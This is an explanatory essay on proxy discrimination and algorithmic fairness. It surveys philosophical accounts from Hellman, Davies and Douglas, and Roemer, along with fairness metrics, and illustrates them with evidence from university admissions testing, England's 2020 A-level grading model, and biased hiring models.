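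She compares this with voting. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting, she may sign a form that lets Paul vote for her. Nobody checks whether their opinions correlate. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place, without giving her any say, that person would be her proxy under the rules, but the vote would no longer be hers. To know what counts as a proper proxy, we need to know what voting is for.

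A theory of proxies for discrimination likewise needs an account of what discrimination is. Hellman takes two possible accounts from Hu. On the *reasons* view, people discriminate by race only if they treat race as a reason. On the *causes* view, it is enough that race causes the worse treatment. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously sees Jamal, who is Black, as less qualified than Jane, who is white, and so hires Jane. Jack discriminates on the causes view but not on the reasons view.

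If discrimination requires a reason, only the intentional account in the table remains possible, and machine-learning models will hardly ever use proxies unless someone instructs them to. If causes are enough, the statistical and historical accounts remain possible too.

To choose among those, we also have to say why the law and morality protect certain traits. Hellman's own answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than, say, treating them differently by the first letter of their surname. So a feature is a normative proxy if the trait helps to cause the outcome through it and using it expresses something similar to using the trait. By this standard:

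- Attendance at Wellesley is a proxy for sex, because people know it as a women's college.
- Postcode is plausibly a proxy for race, given the public associations of redlining, but this is a closer case.
- A preference for applicants whose parents didn't go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students.

Hellman offers these premises as an illustration and doesn't defend them in the paper. Her more general argument doesn't depend on them. That argument explains why people who agree on all the facts about a model can still disagree about whether it uses a proxy. It also makes some disputes about the constitutive account less important. For example, an employer that rejects wheelchair users should face the same standard whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it.

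Her own test is harder to apply to a combination of many weak features. People recognise Wellesley as a women's college, but a weighted sum of 101 browsing habits has no obvious public meaning, even if it identifies women almost perfectly.

### Perfect proxies

Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, consider an extreme version of this problem in criminal sentencing. Traditional tools for predicting reoffending use a few variables chosen by people, such as age, marital status and history of alcohol abuse. A machine-learning tool with much more data might find what Davies and Douglas call a *perfect proxy* for race. This is a combination of features that captures the correlation between race and recorded reoffending so fully that adding race to the model would not change anyone's risk category.

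Davies and Douglas call a set of features a perfect proxy for a trait if the trait adds nothing once we know the features. This reverses Prince and Schwarcz's condition, under which a feature is a proxy if it adds nothing once we know the trait.

A perfect proxy in this sense doesn't have to reveal anyone's race. Suppose deprivation fully explains the racial gap in recorded reoffending. An accurate measure of deprivation would then be a perfect proxy, even if many people of every race were deprived. A set of shopping habits that identified everyone's race would also qualify. A model using either proxy would classify people the same way if race were added, but only the model using shopping habits would work by identifying race.

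Davies and Douglas consider whether using a perfect proxy is as bad as using race openly, under several explanations of why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong because it penalises people for things they can't control, the objection normally applies to older tools, perfect proxies and open use of race. If the problem is that crude categories ignore individual differences, machine-learning tools may be better than older ones because they use more detailed information, whether or not that information includes race.

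Under explanations based on outcomes, using a perfect proxy for race may not be fully equivalent to using race openly. The two produce identical classifications, so they have the same direct effect on who gets a longer sentence. But they may differ in psychological effects such as humiliation, which depend on what people know about the tool.

An imperfect proxy can be better or worse than a perfect one. For example, members of a group may face more deprivation, which raises reoffending, but have stronger family ties, which lower it. A traditional tool that measures only deprivation will exaggerate the group's risk, and a more complete model would correct this. But if the traditional tool measures the group's deprivation badly, a better model could widen the gap between groups.

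Davies and Douglas also think an action's public meaning can make it disrespectful even when nobody has a hostile attitude. They imagine that everyone in Springfield hates the people of Shelbyville. Nobody in either town knows that Springfield is entirely white and Shelbyville entirely Black, or that racism drove Shelbyville's founders out of Springfield. Once these facts become widely known, saying "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" becomes racially disrespectful, even though the hatred hasn't changed. The disrespect would be much less clear if Shelbyville were only 55 percent Black and Springfield 55 percent white.

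They conclude that using a perfect proxy could be as disrespectful as using race, at least when people know about it, the group has suffered racial oppression and nobody has tried to reduce the harm. This suggests how Hellman's test could cover obscure combinations of features, which would gain a public meaning once people discovered what they did. Awkwardly, though, a company that never examined its model could avoid the charge of disrespect until someone else examined it.

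### Do practitioners need a single definition?

Developers have to decide how to handle features even though philosophers still disagree about why discrimination is wrong. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes one consistent criterion, based on proxy capacity, for features of any type and groups of any size. It criticises the requirement that a feature predict the target only through the trait, because checking this requires labels and because, under it, the same feature can be a proxy in one task but not in another.

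That dependence on the task can be useful, though. The sickle cell test is an obvious feature for predicting sickle cell anaemia, but it would be very suspicious in a model of loan repayment, even though it could reveal race equally well in both.

Capacity also varies with the setting. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. The language someone speaks at home is a much better predictor of whether they are an immigrant if the model also uses the country they live in. A developer who measures capacity still has to choose a population, a set of other features and a cut-off.

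Weerts and colleagues treat capacity and use together as warning signs of one kind of direct discrimination under EU law, but they caution that a model without these signs may still be unlawful. Tschantz doubts that any single definition of a proxy will work, because a precise one will either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that programmers already make these choices, often by intuition, and that the law gives them little guidance. A shared measure of capacity would make their choices easier to compare. But it could give the support group and the sickle cell test similar scores, and the developer would still need a reason to ban one and keep the other.

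## Which features should count as relevant?

Developers often defend a feature by saying that it is relevant, which can mean at least three things:

- It helps to predict the target.
- It measures something that the job, course or loan requires.
- It is fair to hold the person to it, as with a free choice.

A feature can pass one test and fail another.

| Feature and decision | Predicts the target | Measures a requirement | Fair to hold the person to it |
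|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from home, for predicting who will quit | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| A driving licence, for a delivery job where every applicant has one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Job skills that an applicant's underfunded school didn't teach | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Learning the violin as an adult, for a mortgage | Presumably not | No | Yes |

Courts sometimes explain the restrictions on using race and sex by calling these traits irrelevant. Hellman points out that they are relevant in the first sense, because they help to predict many outcomes, including loan repayment. The law restricts their use even when using them would make predictions more accurate. If the law is right, predictive value alone can't justify using a feature.

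### The case for accuracy

Some people think accuracy is enough. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) describes a libertarian view of equal opportunity that lets a company use any information it legitimately holds, including race. A milder view, formal equality of opportunity, rules out race and sex but allows any qualification that serves the institution's legitimate aims. It would allow a degree requirement even if prejudice had kept many women out of university.

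The best argument for relying on accuracy is about responsibility. A bank that opened last year didn't segregate the city or underfund its schools. If it has to ignore how segregation and underfunding affected people's finances, it pays for wrongs that others committed.

Excluding a predictive feature can also hurt applicants. Suppose a lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $600 on each default. One feature divides the applicants into a safer half, of whom 95 percent would repay, and a riskier half, of whom 75 percent would. With this feature, the lender approves only the safer half and earns an average of $65 per loan. Without it, the lender can't tell the two halves apart. Overall, 85 percent of applicants would repay, so lending to all of them would lose an average of $5 per loan. The lender would have to charge more or stop lending. If it stopped, the safer half would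 lose their loans and the riskier half would still get none.

Lending to the riskier half anyway could also harm them. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach more Black applicants. If many of the new borrowers then default and lose their homes, they may end up worse off than if the bank had turned them down.

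This argument depends on the data being accurate. Correcting biased labels, such as the promotion records described earlier, would improve accuracy. Cases are harder when the data accurately record the effects of earlier injustice.

### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, thinks an institution is responsible for how it responds to an injustice, even one it had no part in. On her account, an institution compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice, or an immediate effect of it, as a reason for acting and so makes the harm worse or more lasting. She counts this as a moral reason against the action, though other reasons can outweigh it.

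Her clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that wants accurate prices will charge Amy more. The abuse then costs her money as well. Although somebody else abused Amy, the insurer chose to base her price on that abuse.

In a second, less direct example, Aliyah lacks job skills because her school received less than its fair share of public money. An employer rejects her because she lacks those skills, without considering her school. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, because it decides which skills to look for and how much they count. But it bears less responsibility than the state does.

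Replacing one feature with another may not make a prediction fairer. Hellman imagines Darnell, who has a low salary because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using income and turns to credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination and low pay may have affected all three, so the new model could compound the same injustice.

Hellman grants that insurers, employers and lenders have good reasons to want accurate predictions, but she thinks Amy's insurer should still charge her the normal price. An insurer that did this alone might lose customers to its competitors, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. Many American states have passed such a law. In hiring and lending, Hellman accepts that the duty may help only people who fall slightly short of their rivals or of the lender's standard.

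The duty also depends on causes that an institution can rarely prove. A lender doesn't know whether discrimination lowered a particular applicant's income. Hellman answers that an institution should act on the best evidence it has, and that the reason against using a feature is weaker when injustice is less likely to have caused it.

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate kind of wrong. He thinks Amy's case troubles us partly because the insurer adds a burden to someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own. That would be just as true if bad luck, rather than abuse, had put her in that position. The insurer also seems to treat the abuse as acceptable by using it as just another input to a formula.

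To test Hellman's account, he imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has experienced little racism. An institution rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates that holds only because of racial injustice. The rejection doesn't worsen any earlier wrong to her, yet it seems objectionable in much the same way as one that does.

Eidelson's own objection to relying on accuracy is that accurate selection perpetuates group disadvantage. When race or sex correlates with wealth and good jobs, employers stereotype applicants, and people who expect rejection have less reason to build skills. Segregated social networks then spread the disadvantage. Accurate selection would sustain this pattern even if an institution could foresee everyone's performance. Real predictions make the problem worse because the strongest candidates from a disadvantaged group tend to have less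 in common with other high performers, so a model is more likely to miss them.

On Hellman's view, an institution has a reason to discount a particular feature because of how applicants came to have it. On Eidelson's view, it has a reason to change who is selected, regardless of that history, and it could do so by keeping the most accurate model and setting different cut-offs. Eidelson's view also depends on results, so he would favour stricter mortgage criteria if relaxing them really did leave Black borrowers worse off.

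### Fairness relative to merit

Many statistical definitions of fairness require an algorithm to treat people of equal merit equally. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that "merit" here means whatever the decision-maker wants, such as productivity. One common definition, *predictive parity*, requires the people an employer hires from each group to be equally productive on average. Formally, E[M | W = 1, A = a] must be the same for every group a, where M is merit, W = 1 means that the employer hires the person, and A is the person's group.

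Suppose that because of unequal schooling, 500 of 1,000 applicants in one group would be productive, compared with 100 of 1,000 in another. An employer with perfect foresight hires those 600 people. All of them are productive, so average productivity among those hired is the same in both groups and the algorithm counts as fair, although five out of six jobs go to the first group. By this definition, an employer that predicts perfectly and maximises profit can never be unfair.

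Kasy and Abebe also object that these definitions cover only how people fare within the algorithm, and so leave out whether unequal treatment there might make up for inequality elsewhere. They add that the definitions compare groups but leave out inequality within each group. They would rather ask how an algorithm changes the distribution of things that people themselves care about, such as income, and who gets to choose its objective.

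When a company reports that its model passes such a test, it gives no evidence that applicants had a fair chance to become productive. This objection doesn't imply that employers should ignore productivity, and it doesn't apply to fairness definitions that leave merit out, such as equal selection rates.

### Roemer's equality of opportunity

The economist John Roemer offers a way to separate inequalities that people can fairly be held to from those they can't. As Heidari and colleagues present it, the method has five steps:

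1. List the *circumstances*, meaning factors for which it would be wrong to hold people accountable, such as their parents' wealth. Roemer proposes that societies decide this democratically.
2. Group people with the same circumstances into a *type*.
3. Call everything that can justify unequal results *effort*. This is a technical term and can cover more than hard work.
4. Measure each person's effort by their rank within their type.
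5. Choose a policy that gives people of equal rank the same prospects, whatever their type.

Under a policy φ, the distribution of results F at each rank π between 0 and 1 must be the same for every type, so F^φ(· | c, π) = F^φ(· | c′, π) for any two types c and c′.

The fourth step is the unusual one. If pupils at poor schools study less on average, Roemer treats that average as a fact about their situation that no individual pupil is accountable for. An alternative based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls compares absolute levels of effort.

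Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and sex as the circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer's version gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their sex. It may also give Bob a worse job than Alice.

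Test scores can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose a university has four places and ten applicants, five from well-funded schools and five from poorly funded ones.

| Rank within type | Score, well-funded schools | Score, poorly funded schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 76 |
| 2 | 84 | 68 |
| 3 | 78 | 60 |
| 4 | 72 | 52 |
| 5 | 66 | 44 |

The applicant with 78 comes ahead of the one with 76 by raw score but behind by rank within their school, because 78 is only the third best score from a well-funded school and 76 is the best from a poorly funded one. Admitting four applicants by raw score would select those with 90, 84, 78 and 76. Using rank instead would admit the applicant with 68 in place of the one with 78.

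Selecting by rank admits the same share of each type, here two out of five. It can also admit people who are less prepared. If students need a score of 70 to follow the lectures, the applicant with 68 has earned a place by Roemer's standard but doesn't meet the course's requirements. The university would have to teach the missing material or accept a higher risk of failure.

### Applying the idea to predictions

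Heidari and colleagues divide a person's features into those the person is accountable for, such as job experience, and those the person isn't accountable for, such as race and perhaps zip code. They don't specify which features belong in each group. A feature that race influences could still be treated as one the person is accountable for, and in causal models such a feature is called a resolving variable.

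They then compare what a person gets from a prediction, a, with what the person should get given the accountable features, d. The difference, u = a − d, is the advantage or disadvantage from the model's errors. The Rawlsian version requires people with the same d to face the same distribution of u, whatever their race or other irrelevant features. Roemer's version requires this of people whose d has the same rank within their type.

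Several standard measures of fairness fit this scheme, but they make different assumptions about what people should get:

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | What people should get |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The rate of positive decisions | The same for everyone |
| Equality of odds | Error rates among people with the same true label | What their true label indicates |
| Predictive value parity | How often a given prediction is correct | What the model predicts for them |

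Equality of odds, for instance, treats everyone who would repay a loan as equally deserving and everyone who would default as equally undeserving. This assumption is doubtful if job discrimination caused some of the defaults. The assumption behind predictive value parity sounds odder, but Heidari and colleagues compare it to drunk-driving laws, which punish people for the risk they took whether or not they crashed.

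*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) develops a more general test. In it, U is the benefit a person receives, G is a socially important group, and J is whatever justifies unequal results in a particular setting, such as need or contribution. A procedure is fair only if people with the same J have the same expected benefit whichever group they belong to, so that E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j) for all groups g and g′ and every value j.

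They illustrate the choice of J with a grader who marks papers from 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In both groups, two thirds of the A grades and two thirds of the B grades are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A-quality papers receive an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did. If the paper's quality is what justifies the grade, the grader is unfair to Buddhists, even though the grades are equally reliable for both groups.

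This test applies to results and doesn't rule out any feature directly. A procedure could favour people born on odd dates and still pass, as long as no socially important group lost out. A grader who misjudges young students' papers can be unfair to a religious group whose members are younger, even if religion plays no part in the grading. Loi and colleagues require the link between age and religion to be a lasting feature of the society. They present the test as a necessary condition for fairness, so a procedure that passes may still be unfair for another reason.

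### Does effort depend on circumstances?

An obvious objection is that circumstances affect how hard people try. A student who works nights to support a family has less time and energy for homework. This objection has no good answer under the Rawlsian version, which assumes that circumstances don't affect effort.

Roemer's use of ranks deals with the problem only for recorded circumstances. Among the applicants from poorly funded schools, the one who scored 76 may have had a private tutor, while the one who scored 44 may have been caring for a sick parent. Ranking them by score treats the first as having made more effort.

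The university could define narrower types to account for tutoring and family care. But with enough details, each of the ten applicants would be the only member of a type and would rank first within it. Anyone who believes that circumstances fully explain effort would have nothing left to rank. Talent raises a similar difficulty because people don't choose it. Rawls still accepts it as a source of unequal positions, but others disagree.

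Ranking also requires a measurement that varies within each type. In the earlier certificate example, the university could treat access to the course as a circumstance, but it couldn't use certificates to rank the people without access, because none of them could earn one.

### Effort-centred fairness in lending

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) uses "effort" in a different sense, to mean how much a rejected applicant would have to change to get a loan. It assigns an amount of effort to changing each changeable feature, such as income or debt, and finds the combination of changes that would lift the applicant to the cut-off with the least effort. Its fairness standard is met when this least effort is, on average, the same for rejected women and rejected men.

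To reduce a gap, they train the model to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the difference between the two averages. One version treats each feature as separately adjustable, while a causal version accounts for the way changing one feature can change others, as when a higher income lowers the ratio of debt to income.

They tested this on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. About 93 percent of both women and men avoided serious default, and their average credit scores were almost identical. But rejected women were further from approval on average than rejected men, including under a model trained to approve women and men at equal rates. This gap varied considerably over five runs. The simpler penalty reduced it by about 60 percent at the highest setting, with little loss of accuracy. The causal version reduced it by more than 90 percent, but was less accurate and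 increased expected losses.

All of these people had received mortgages. The "rejected" applicants were those the model scored below its cut-off, and the study didn't follow anyone who tried to improve an application. Fang and colleagues also caution that a gap in effort doesn't prove unfairness, because one group may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment. Closing the gap also doesn't necessarily help the disadvantaged group. They suggest that the simpler penalty may have made the model stricter with borderline applicants, some of whom it would otherwise have approved.

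The method also counts an extra $10,000 of income as equal effort for women and men, even if discrimination makes it harder for women to get a raise. For one applicant with an income of $92,000, the plan rated as requiring the least effort was to earn about $25,000 more, raise a credit score of 662 by 13 points, slightly reduce the loan and other debts, and find a co-borrower. All five plans the method produced for this applicant required a co-borrower, and finding one may depend more on the applicant's family and friends than on anything Roemer would call effort.

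## What has happened in university admissions?

American universities often give credit for advanced courses that many applicants' schools never taught. The main official evidence comes from the Civil Rights Data Collection, a federal survey of nearly every public school. In 2021–22, 48 percent of high schools offered calculus, as Najarro (2025) reports in *What the Latest Civil Rights Data Show About Racial Disparities in Schools*. About 35 percent of high schools where more than three quarters of students were Black or Latino offered it, compared with 54 percent of schools where those students made up less than a quarter. For computer science, the figures were 42 and 54 percent. Black students made up 15 percent of high school enrolment but only 6 percent of students in Advanced Placement (AP) mathematics, which is taught at college level.

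The government published the 2023–24 survey in September 2026, at first only as raw files, according to NPR's *Federal civil rights data about students is finally out*. A summary report followed that month, but it doesn't break down calculus enrolment by race, as Just Equations' *Disappearing Data Act* points out. The latest official summary of those figures is therefore still the one for 2021–22. In *Look Again*, Gopalan, Frankenberg and Morgan (2026) analysed the newer data and again found unequal access to advanced courses.

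Whether a school offers calculus explains only part of the difference in who takes it. K-12 Dive describes a study of high-achieving students in which 10 percent of Black students and 15 percent of Latino students took AP or International Baccalaureate calculus, compared with 19 percent of white and 46 percent of Asian students. So even a university that records which courses each school offers can't tell whether an applicant chose not to take calculus or never got a place in the class.

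### The dispute over entrance tests

Applicants from every school can take the same SAT or ACT, the two main American entrance tests, while grading standards differ between schools. Critics of the tests say the scores largely reflect family income and schooling.

Rothstein (2004), in *College performance predictions and the SAT*, examined how well the SAT predicts first-year grades at the University of California. Such studies usually cover only admitted students, and those admitted with low scores probably had other strengths. Using a method designed to correct for this selection, Rothstein estimated that the SAT contributed about 20 percent less to the prediction than the usual methods implied. Much of the SAT's predictive power came from its correlation with the demographic make-up of applicants' high schools, and the part of the score unrelated to that make-up was notably less predictive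 than the full score. A university that uses the SAT may therefore be partly rewarding applicants for attending a wealthy school, even if it would never do so directly.

Later studies found that the score keeps much of its predictive power after such adjustments. *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships* covers 143,606 students at 110 colleges and re-examines University of California data. The SAT added predictive power in every dataset.

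Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, studied 14,620 students who entered several of the most selective American private colleges between 2017 and 2023. "Ivy-Plus" means the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. The table shows how much higher first-year grades were, on a four-point scale, for every extra 100 SAT points.

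| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in grades per 100 SAT points |
|---|---|
| College and year | 0.170 |
| Also high school grades | 0.166 |
| Also race, sex, family income and other admissions data | 0.105 |
| Also the particular high school | 0.099 |

About 40 percent of the original difference disappears by the last row, which compares students from the same high school. This fits Rothstein's finding that scores carry a lot of information about background. But most of the difference remains, so the SAT isn't just a measure of which school someone attended.

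Friedman and colleagues also checked whether the test understates what disadvantaged students can do. If it did, these students should get better college grades than others with the same score, but they didn't. At a score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had grades 0.03 points lower than others, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Grades were 0.07 points lower for students who were the first in their families to attend college, and 0.11 points lower for students from underrepresented racial groups.

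As with the certificates, equally accurate predictions don't show that applicants had an equal chance to prepare, since poor schooling can lower both their scores and their later grades. The data also leave out everyone the colleges rejected.

High school grades were a weak predictor at these colleges. Among students with the same test scores and background, those with a 4.0 average did less than 0.1 points better than those with 3.2. Other research on the University of California found that high school grades predicted better than test scores, and a study of Chicago public school pupils found that grades were also the better predictor of graduation. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation may have made grades less informative at the top, where many applicants are close to the maximum. Their results are therefore a poor guide for less selective universities.

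### Optional tests and withheld scores

Nearly all American colleges that still required tests made them optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, students who withheld their scores earned about the same first-year grades as students who reported an SAT score of 1300.

In 2024, Dartmouth professors advising the college on its testing policy found that hundreds of less advantaged applicants had withheld scores of around 1400 that would have helped them. A score of 1400 was low for Dartmouth but could be outstanding for the applicant's school, and the admissions office took the school into account. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) estimates that reporting a score raised such applicants' chance of admission from 2.9 to 10.2 percent. Since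 applicants chose whether to report, some of that difference may have other causes.

Dartmouth brought back its standardized test requirement in 2024. By March 2025, eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had announced that they would do the same, and Princeton followed that October.

### California without the SAT

The University of California stopped considering test scores altogether after its governing board voted to do so in 2020. Applications then rose, especially at Berkeley, UCLA and San Diego (Rothstein, 2026, *University of California admissions and the SAT*). The racial make-up of the applicants hardly changed, but Black, Latino and American Indian students became a larger share of those admitted to the most selective campuses. This began at most campuses in 2021, the first year without scores, but a year earlier at Berkeley, after the admissions director had moved test scores from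 the top of each applicant's file to the end. The pandemic and other changes happened around the same time, so the policy may not explain all of the increase.

In 2026, some faculty members signed open letters asking the university to bring the SAT back, and many complained that new students were less well prepared. Rothstein replies that preparation has declined across the country. Eighth-grade mathematics scores have been falling since about 2013, and enrolment in pre-calculus has doubled at the University of Southern California, where tests are optional. Students who entered in 2024 were more likely to return for a second year than those who entered in 2018 or 2019. That is reassuring, but the return rate is a coarse measure because students can fail calculus and still come back. A national decline also doesn't rule out an additional effect from dropping the test.

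The two sides also disagree about which high schools benefit. Zvezdelina Stankova, a Berkeley mathematician who helped organise one of the letters, argues that applicants from the strongest schools now have a lower chance of getting in. At University High in Irvine, where nearly 70 percent of pupils meet the state standard in mathematics, Berkeley admitted 11.8 percent of applicants in 2023–25. At Hollywood High, where fewer than 20 percent meet it, Berkeley admitted 15.9 percent. But about half of University High's graduates applied, compared with a seventh of Hollywood High's. Berkeley therefore admitted 5.7 percent of all University High graduates and 2.3 percent of all Hollywood High graduates.

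Across California high schools, the correlation between pupils' proficiency and the rate of admission to Berkeley is −0.23 if the rate is admissions per applicant and +0.56 if it is admissions per pupil at the school. Neither figure shows whether Berkeley treats similar applicants alike, because the rate per applicant falls when more weak candidates apply, and the rate per pupil counts people who never applied. A fair test would compare applicants with similar records from different schools.

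Rothstein's main objection to the SAT would hold even if the scores were accurate. Parents' income also predicts college grades, yet few universities would openly prefer richer applicants for that reason. This argument applies less to the predictive power the SAT still has among students from the same school whose parents have similar incomes.

### When dropping a test helps

The model by Garg, Li and Monachou shows why dropping a test can have opposite effects at different universities. Each applicant has a true skill level, q, which follows the same bell curve in every group. The university sees several features, each equal to skill plus an error whose size can differ by feature and by group: θₖ = q + εₖ.

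In the model, the college knows the average error for each group and subtracts it, so a test that marks one group down by 50 points on average does no harm. Random error remains, so the college weights each feature by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error.

If skill has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the precisions for a group add up to I, then the college's estimates for that group have a variance of I/(1 + I). When I is small, the estimates cluster near 0, so few members of the group have estimates above a high cut-off, as with the short school records described earlier.

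The figures below come from applying the model to a college that has places for 10 percent of its applicants. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Average skill is given in standard deviations above the mean.

| Precision of other features | Precision of the test | B's share of places, with and without the test | Average skill of the class, with and without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
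| A: 1, B: 0.25 | 1 for both | 45% and 25% | 1.37 and 1.05 |
| 1 for both | A: 4, B: 0.25 | 39% and 50% | 1.47 and 1.24 |
| 1 for both | 0.25 for both, but half of B can't take it | 33% and 50% | 1.20 and 1.24 |

If school records are a poor guide to skill in group B, the test gives that group's best applicants a way to stand out, so dropping it lowers both diversity and the quality of the class. If the test itself is much noisier for group B, dropping it raises diversity but lowers quality. Dropping the test raises both when it adds little information and keeps many good students from applying.

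These results depend on assumptions that a real university can't take for granted. The groups may differ in preparation by the time they apply, even if they were equally able at birth. The university also has to know how noisy each feature is for each group and be allowed to adjust for that noise. American law restricts such adjustments when the groups are racial.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

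In England, most university offers depend on A-levels, the exams that pupils take at about 18. The government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades instead. For a large class, it worked as follows:

1. Teachers gave each pupil a grade for each subject and ranked all the pupils taking it, without ties.
2. Ofqual took the school's past results in that subject, usually from the previous three years.
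3. It adjusted them for how this year's pupils had done in their exams at 16, compared with earlier pupils.
4. It handed out the resulting set of grades in order of the teachers' ranking.
5. It adjusted grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

For each grade, the third step used the formula c + r(q − p). Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who got the grade, q is the share of this year's pupils expected to get it based on their earlier exam results, and p is the same expected share for past pupils. The weight r is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

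Suppose a school has 40 pupils in a subject, and 10 percent of its past pupils got an A. Based on their earlier results, 15 percent of those past pupils were expected to get an A, compared with 20 percent of this year's pupils. With complete records, the school gets 10 + (20 − 15) = 15 percent, or six As, before the national adjustment. If the teachers thought ten pupils deserved an A, those ranked seventh to tenth get a lower grade. Their own work and earlier results can't change that, because the model used earlier results only to describe the group as a whole.

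The method didn't work for very small classes, because a few past pupils are a poor guide to the next ones. For classes of up to about five pupils, Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone. For classes of about five to fifteen, it combined them with the model, and for larger classes it relied on the model. Teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, so pupils in small classes had an advantage.

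Private schools have more small classes. Compared with 2019, the share of grades that were A or A* (the top grade) rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensive schools, and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. About 39 percent of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and roughly 2 percent were higher. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August and let pupils keep the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. In the end, 38 percent of grades were A or A*, compared with 25 percent in 2019.

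Ofqual designed the model to keep national results stable, and it largely did. But universities admit individuals, and an exceptional pupil at a school with weak past results had little chance of an exceptional grade. The teachers' grades removed this problem, but they were much higher overall and depended on how generous each pupil's teachers had been.

### Legacy status, athletics and non-academic ratings

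Some features favour wealthy applicants without predicting success. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2023), Chetty, Deming and Friedman linked college admissions records to tax records and test scores. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with similar scores. About two thirds of this gap arose because the colleges admitted the richer applicants at higher rates. The rest came from differences in who applied and who accepted an offer.

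Preferences for the children of alumni, known as *legacies*, explained almost half of rich applicants' advantage in admission. Recruitment of athletes, who tend to come from richer families, explained about a quarter. The rest came from ratings of non-academic achievements such as extracurricular activities, which were higher for applicants from private schools with affluent pupils. The flagship public universities in the study gave rich applicants no such advantage.

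Chetty, Deming and Friedman also looked at what students did after college, adjusting for the benefit of the college itself. The three features that helped rich applicants were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with later success, while test scores were highly predictive. A college that wants to predict achievement would therefore lose little by dropping legacy preferences but could lose useful information by dropping test scores. It might still keep legacy preferences to please donors or athletic recruitment to win games, but neither aim has much to do with academic promise. Since September 2025, California has barred private colleges from favouring the children of alumni and donors.

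### Percentage plans

Features that reproduce inequality can also help reduce it. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, notes that an admissions office could use zip code, high school and parents' income to pursue diversity without considering race. *Percentage plans* similarly guarantee university places to the best pupils at every high school in a state.

Texas adopted its plan in 1997, after a federal court stopped its universities from considering race. Students in the top tenth of their high school class could attend any public university in the state, including the flagship in Austin. Demand was so high that the state later let the Austin campus limit automatic admissions to about three quarters of its places for Texans. The campus tightened its threshold to the top 5 percent for students entering in 2026.

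The plan works because schools are segregated. Two schools might have 100 pupils each, one with 90 from group A and 10 from group B, and the other the reverse. If rank within each school is unrelated to group, the top tenths of the two schools will together be about half A and half B, even if every pupil at one school outscores every pupil at the other. If the schools were integrated but group B arrived less well prepared, most of the top tenth at both schools would come from group A. The plan resembles Roemer's ranking of people within types, with the high school as the only circumstance that counts. It therefore helps rich pupils at a poor school as much as poor ones, and doesn't help poor pupils at a rich school.

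The best evidence on the effects of Texas's top ten percent plan is encouraging. In *Winners and Losers?*, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023) found that pupils near the top of their class at schools that had previously sent few students to the University of Texas at Austin became more likely to attend college and to graduate, with some evidence that they later earned more. Pupils just below the top at schools that had traditionally sent many students there often ended up at less selective colleges, but they were no less likely to graduate and earned no less.

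The gain in racial diversity was more limited. *Changes in Texas University Admissions Post-Hopwood* (Long and Tienda, 2008) used records from Texas universities and found that new admissions criteria did not fully restore the Black and Hispanic shares of admitted students. Some families also chose less competitive high schools in response. *Jockeying for Position* (Cullen, Long and Reback, 2013) found that pupils who did this usually displaced a minority pupil from the top tenth of the class, which slightly reduced minority students' share of the guaranteed places.

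## What has happened in hiring?

Reuters revealed in 2018 that Amazon had built and then abandoned a model to rate job applicants. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the company had trained it on a decade of its own hiring data, which showed that it tended to hire men. The model learned to mark down CVs that mentioned all-women colleges. The bias came from the labels, which were Amazon's past hiring decisions, and the college names let the model apply it to individual women.

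Many ordinary résumé details can both predict performance and reveal a protected trait.

| Detail | Why it might predict performance | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in employment | Skills may be out of date | Illness or disability, or time spent raising children |
| A long commute | People who live far away may quit sooner | Race, in a segregated city |
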